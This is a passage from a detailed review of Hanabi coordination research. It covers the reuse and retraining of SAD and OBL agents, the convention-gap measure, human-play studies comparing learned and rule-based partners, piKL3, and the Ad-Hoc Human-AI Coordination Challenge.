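It isn't always clear whether a study reused Hu's code, his trained agents or both. *Lifelong Hanabi*, by Hadi Nekoei and colleagues, needs the SAD code and a pool of trained agents, but it is unconfirmed whether that pool included Hu's checkpoints. The same is true of their 2023 work on few-shot coordination, in which agents adapt to a new partner over a few games. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) also used Hanabi and had Foerster as a co-author, but that doesn't establish that it reused the code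 or the agents.

### Old software and new versions

Retraining may become more common as the original software ages. The SAD instructions specify CUDA 10.1, a 2019 release that predates the GPUs many laboratories now use. A user with a newer card has to update PyTorch, recompile the C++ parts and check that the agents still get their published scores.

DeepMind has archived the Hanabi Learning Environment, so nobody can submit fixes to the repository, and each group that uses it has to find or write its own. Ecosyste.ms lists 157 forks, and 22 issues that were still open when DeepMind archived it.

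Forkel and colleagues wrote a new version of OBL rather than use the old code. They wrote it for JaxMARL, a collection of games and learning algorithms that run on GPUs. Foerster, who worked on the original OBL, was a co-author. The new version's level 6 agents scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play, matching the score of off-team learning.

The new version still takes a lot of computing. Each two-player run up to level 6 took more than 240 hours on an Nvidia L40S, so the four runs would have taken at least 40 days on one card. Forkel and colleagues say an ordinary PPO agent takes more than 40 hours, so PPO is a faster baseline for anyone who only needs strong cross-play.

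A rewrite also produces different agents. Repeating the Any-Play comparison requires the original weights, as does testing a new agent with the same OBL partners as an earlier study. Converting those weights to newer software would preserve the agents without retraining. Before playing full games, users can check that the converted network gives each move the same value as the original network does in the same position.

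### Hanabi research in 2026

Recent work less often tries to beat Hu's agents, but some of it still depends on them. Wolski and colleagues borrowed only the other-play method and used it in a different game. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models in Hanabi, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

Ramesh and colleagues compare these results with the published SPARTA score of more than 23 points. But their teams keep their points after losing all three lives, so the real gap is probably larger. Each language-model average also comes from only ten games per team size.

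In their main experiments, the language models play only with other language models. Replacing one of five o4-mini players with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points, whereas mixing SAD agents usually ruins the game. These experiments don't test whether a language model could cooperate with a SAD or OBL agent. Ramesh and colleagues didn't use OBL as a teacher either. They trained a small model on games and move ratings from other language models.

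Fukushima and colleagues, at the Honda Research Institute, ran the released OBL agents to measure how much players rely on information beyond the literal content of hints. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them are playable. A player who knows only this and plays the card should fail five times in eight. If players fail much less often with such cards, they must have learned something more from their partners' choices. The researchers' measure, the convention gap, is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

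Fukushima and colleagues proved that this gap averages zero if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. They then ran 1,000 self-play games at each OBL level, including level 5, which the OBL paper doesn't report.

| OBL level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
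|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Higher OBL levels play cards that look riskier than level 1's, yet their plays fail less often. This fits Hu and colleagues' account, in which conventions return gradually as the levels rise. Pairs of human players on an online Hanabi site had a gap of 26.2 points, but the measure doesn't show that OBL and people use the same conventions. A partner who simply hints playable cards also produces a gap.

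Fukushima and colleagues also paired level 1 with level 5. When level 1 played cards that no hint had pointed to, it failed 19.5 percentage points more often than predicted. Small gains on the other cards offset these failures, so its overall gap was close to zero.

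## What have studies with human players found?

In the first test with people, an other-play agent did much better than a self-play agent. In a later study, people preferred a hand-written bot to other-play, though they scored about the same with both. OBL has since earned some of the best ratings from human players. There are only a few such studies because recruiting people and watching them play takes a lot of time. Researchers often use imitations of human players instead.

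### The first test, at a board game club

For the other-play paper, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, using the web interface from the SPARTA repository. The researchers told the players nothing about how the agents played or had learned.

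Hu and colleagues took the self-play agent from the SAD release on GitHub, choosing the one with the best cross-play score. It averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed only in their random seed, so it was a much more cooperative partner than a typical SAD agent. The other-play agent also had the best cross-play score of its group.

Some decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent had the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three (p = 0.004).

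Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, which they thought was more appropriate for partners who had never met. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with other-play and 85% with self-play. If those games had counted as zero, as they do in most of the group's papers, the average could have been no higher than 13.75 for other-play and 3.75 for self-play, and other-play would still have scored higher.

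The test compared only one agent from each method. The agents also came from different versions of the training system, and the newer version generated games twice as fast. Shuffling the colours may therefore not explain the whole difference.

### Other-play against a hand-written bot

Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory then asked whether people would like playing with the other-play agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), they compared this learned agent with SmartBot, a hand-written bot by Arthur O'Dwyer that follows common human conventions. Hu provided the other-play agent, and the team adapted SPARTA's interface. They expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it.

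The 29 participants each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. Participants rated their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

The researchers found no detectable difference in score between SmartBot and the other-play agent (p = 0.709). Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, probably because people were learning. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot: they trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only rating that showed no clear difference, and some participants found other-play undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. One complained about giving the agent information that "he just throws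 away".

Even the three participants who scored 24 in at least one game with other-play all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored a total of 70 points over three games with other-play and only 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated other-play much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that other-play assumes a partner trained for zero-shot coordination. Human players, however, often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

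The researchers didn't detect a difference between the two agents (p = 0.709), but this doesn't show that the agents are equally good. With 29 people and different decks, they could easily have missed a small difference. They chose not to control the decks because they thought the other-play test had used only two decks. They seem to have been mistaken, since Hu and colleagues report comparisons on 20.

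The study also doesn't show that people dislike learned agents in general. SmartBot's author gave it human conventions, whereas the other-play agent learned without any human games, so people may have preferred SmartBot because its conventions were familiar, not because its rules were hand-written. Other-play agents from separate training runs can also play differently, and people might have liked another one more.

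### A follow-up with 241 people

The same laboratory addressed some of these problems with a larger study. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for measurements of an agent's play that would predict how much people like the agent. If such measurements exist, developers could use them during training, when asking people for feedback is too slow.

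The researchers collected publicly available agents, including five rule-based bots, SPARTA, and agents trained with SAD, other-play, Any-Play and OBL. They had each pair of agents play 125 games, then chose eight whose measurements differed widely. The table shows those eight agents' average scores in games without human players.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods |
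|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| Other-play + AUX | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play + AUX | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
| HolmesBot | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| RandomBot | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. They then answered questions about trust, predictability and teamwork, and the researchers combined the answers into a rating from 0 to 35. During play, participants could press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable.

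People gave the OBL agents some of the highest ratings, which showed that they can prefer a learned agent to a hand-written one. They gave other-play and Any-Play low ratings, even though those agents had scored best with agents from other methods, and also scored lower with them than with the OBL agents. This result counts against Lucas and Allen's assumption that an agent that plays well with many kinds of AI partner would suit people too. It fits better with the earlier Clone Bot results, where OBL had also done better than other-play.

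Participants in Siu and colleagues' 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot to other-play. In their follow-up, Siu and colleagues describe the two agents' ratings as comparable and say that this largely agrees with the 2021 study. The difference may be due to the participants' experience. Most of the 2021 participants were experienced players, but only 93 of the 241 in the follow-up rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. Novices in the 2021 study also rated the two agents similarly.

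### What predicted people's ratings

No single measurement predicted the ratings well. The table leaves out RandomBot, whose extreme results make many of the correlations look stronger.

| Measurement | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|
| How closely one player's move is tied to the next player's | 0.33 (curved relationship) |
| Variety of moves | 0.30 |
| Cross-play score, same method | 0.23 |
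| Score with the human player | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. Surprisingly, people's scores with an agent predicted their ratings of it slightly less well than the agent's cross-play score with others of its kind did. One reason may be that each person's score came from only three games and depended partly on the deck, while the cross-play averages came from many more games.

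These correlations also rest on limited evidence. Although the study had 241 participants, each agent has only one value for each measurement taken without people, so the analysis of those measurements compares only seven agents. Three of the seven are OBL agents, which are similar to one another and were popular, so anything they have in common will appear to predict good ratings, whether or not people care about it. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects because many of the measurements are strongly correlated with each other.

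The evidence about obvious mistakes is more direct. Among the moves participants marked as questionable, 13% of discards were cards the agent should have known were playable, and 43% of plays were cards it should have known were unplayable. These mistakes were rare in games between agents, so people seem to notice them.

Siu and colleagues also estimate that if an agent discarded known playable cards one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by nine points. However, every agent except RandomBot did this between 0% and 0.5% of the time, so the estimate goes well beyond the behaviour they observed.

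### The agents that outsiders couldn't test

The follow-up included no agents that had learned from human games. Clone Bot and a stronger agent called piKL3, both from Hu's group, were obvious candidates, but Siu and colleagues left them out because the developers hadn't released them. According to Siu and colleagues, the developers cited difficulties over purchased human data.

For Clone Bot, Hu and colleagues obtained 240,954 two-player games and 113,900 three-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They trained a network to predict each player's next move from everything that player had seen so far. Shuffling the colours, as in other-play, gave the network more varied examples and raised Clone Bot's self-play score from 19.93 to 21.01 with two players and from 13.07 to 17.46 with three, for which there was less data. Clone Bot always makes the move that the network predicts a person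 is most likely to make.

Imitation has a weakness, however. The network copies people's mistakes and can play badly in situations that its examples don't cover. An agent trained to be Clone Bot's ideal partner may then learn to exploit these flaws instead of learning to play well with people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, developed piKL3 to reduce this problem. It has three steps:

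1. Search improves on an imitation of human play while staying close to it. The researchers train a model on the resulting games to represent players of different skill levels.
2. A new agent learns to be a good partner for this model, with a small bonus for choosing moves that people would make.
3. During real games, the agent uses search to avoid severe mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

The search in the first step favours moves according to this rule:

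P(a) is proportional to π_human(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here π_human(a) is the probability that the imitation would make move a, and Q(a) is the expected score after that move, as estimated by search. A larger λ keeps the choice closer to human play and gives less weight to the expected score. Varying λ produces players of different strengths. The group used 500 GPUs for 42 hours to generate 250,000 games this way, which most university laboratories would find difficult to repeat.

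Hu and colleagues then tested piKL3 with 56 people recruited from Reddit, Board Game Arena, Discord and other sites. Each played one game with piKL3, one with a human expert, and one with BR-BC, an agent trained to play as well as possible with a model that simply imitates human play. The site hid the partners' identities, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were AI.

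| Participants | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

piKL3 and BR-BC both had higher average scores than the human experts, but the standard errors were about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the lead isn't certain. The difference between the two agents was too small to be meaningful. Experts still played best with other experts, who often know the same conventions.

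In a second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with BR-BC (p = 0.097), and got perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with BR-BC (p = 0.058). This suggests that piKL3 is a better partner for experts, but neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

These scores can't be compared with the 15.75 from the first other-play test, because Hu and colleagues counted a game as zero if the team lost all its lives and recruited a different group of people. They also didn't include other-play or OBL, arguing that a comparison would be unfair to methods that don't use human data. Outsiders couldn't run piKL3, so they couldn't test it alongside OBL with the same people.

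### Stand-ins that anyone can play against

A group based mainly at the University of Oxford, including Jakob Foerster, has built new programs that imitate human players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Other researchers can use them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained the programs on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

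Each began as a plain imitation and then improved through self-play. To stop it from drifting away from human conventions, the researchers penalised it for departing from the imitation:

training loss = (1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × distance from the imitation

They set λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The self-play training made the stand-ins much more reliable, particularly with three players. The plain three-player imitations scored zero in 66% and 76% of their self-play games, compared with less than 0.4% for the finished stand-ins. The training also made the stand-ins slightly less accurate at predicting human moves. The two-player stand-ins' top choice matched the human move 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points lower than for the plain imitations.

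Dizdarević and colleagues keep the stand-ins on their own server so that nobody can train an agent specifically to play with them. Researchers register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The group also released 3,079 of the human games to encourage methods that learn from a small amount of human data. An optional second task measures how well an agent predicts human moves.

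The initial leaderboard included OBL's released level 4 agent. The researchers could test OBL only in two-player games because they didn't have the weights for the three-player agents that Hu and colleagues had trained for the OBL paper.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| OBL level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| BR-BC | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play (trained with many self-play agents) | 14.01 | 11.55 |
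| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.31 |

OBL had the highest two-player score without using any human games. The other-play score is less informative about the released agents because Dizdarević and colleagues trained their own version with a simpler network that has no memory of earlier moves. That version's median score of 19 was well above its average, which suggests that it often played well but sometimes failed completely. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games.

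Human data can still be useful despite OBL's lead. In two-player games, a BR-BC agent trained with an imitation model based on the full dataset scored 22.59, about 1.5 points more than OBL. The agent had an advantage because the stand-ins learned from the same games, but its score shows how much the small public dataset limits the other entries.

OBL also scored much higher here than the 16.76 it had averaged with Clone Bot, probably in part because the stand-ins imitate stronger players. Two-player games in the hanab.live dataset average 23.09 points, compared with 15.88 in the Board Game Arena data used for piKL3. The hanab.live players follow a shared set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. A high score therefore suggests that an agent would play well with experienced players who know these conventions, but it may not play well with casual players like those in the first other-play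 test. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between the stand-ins and real people for future work.
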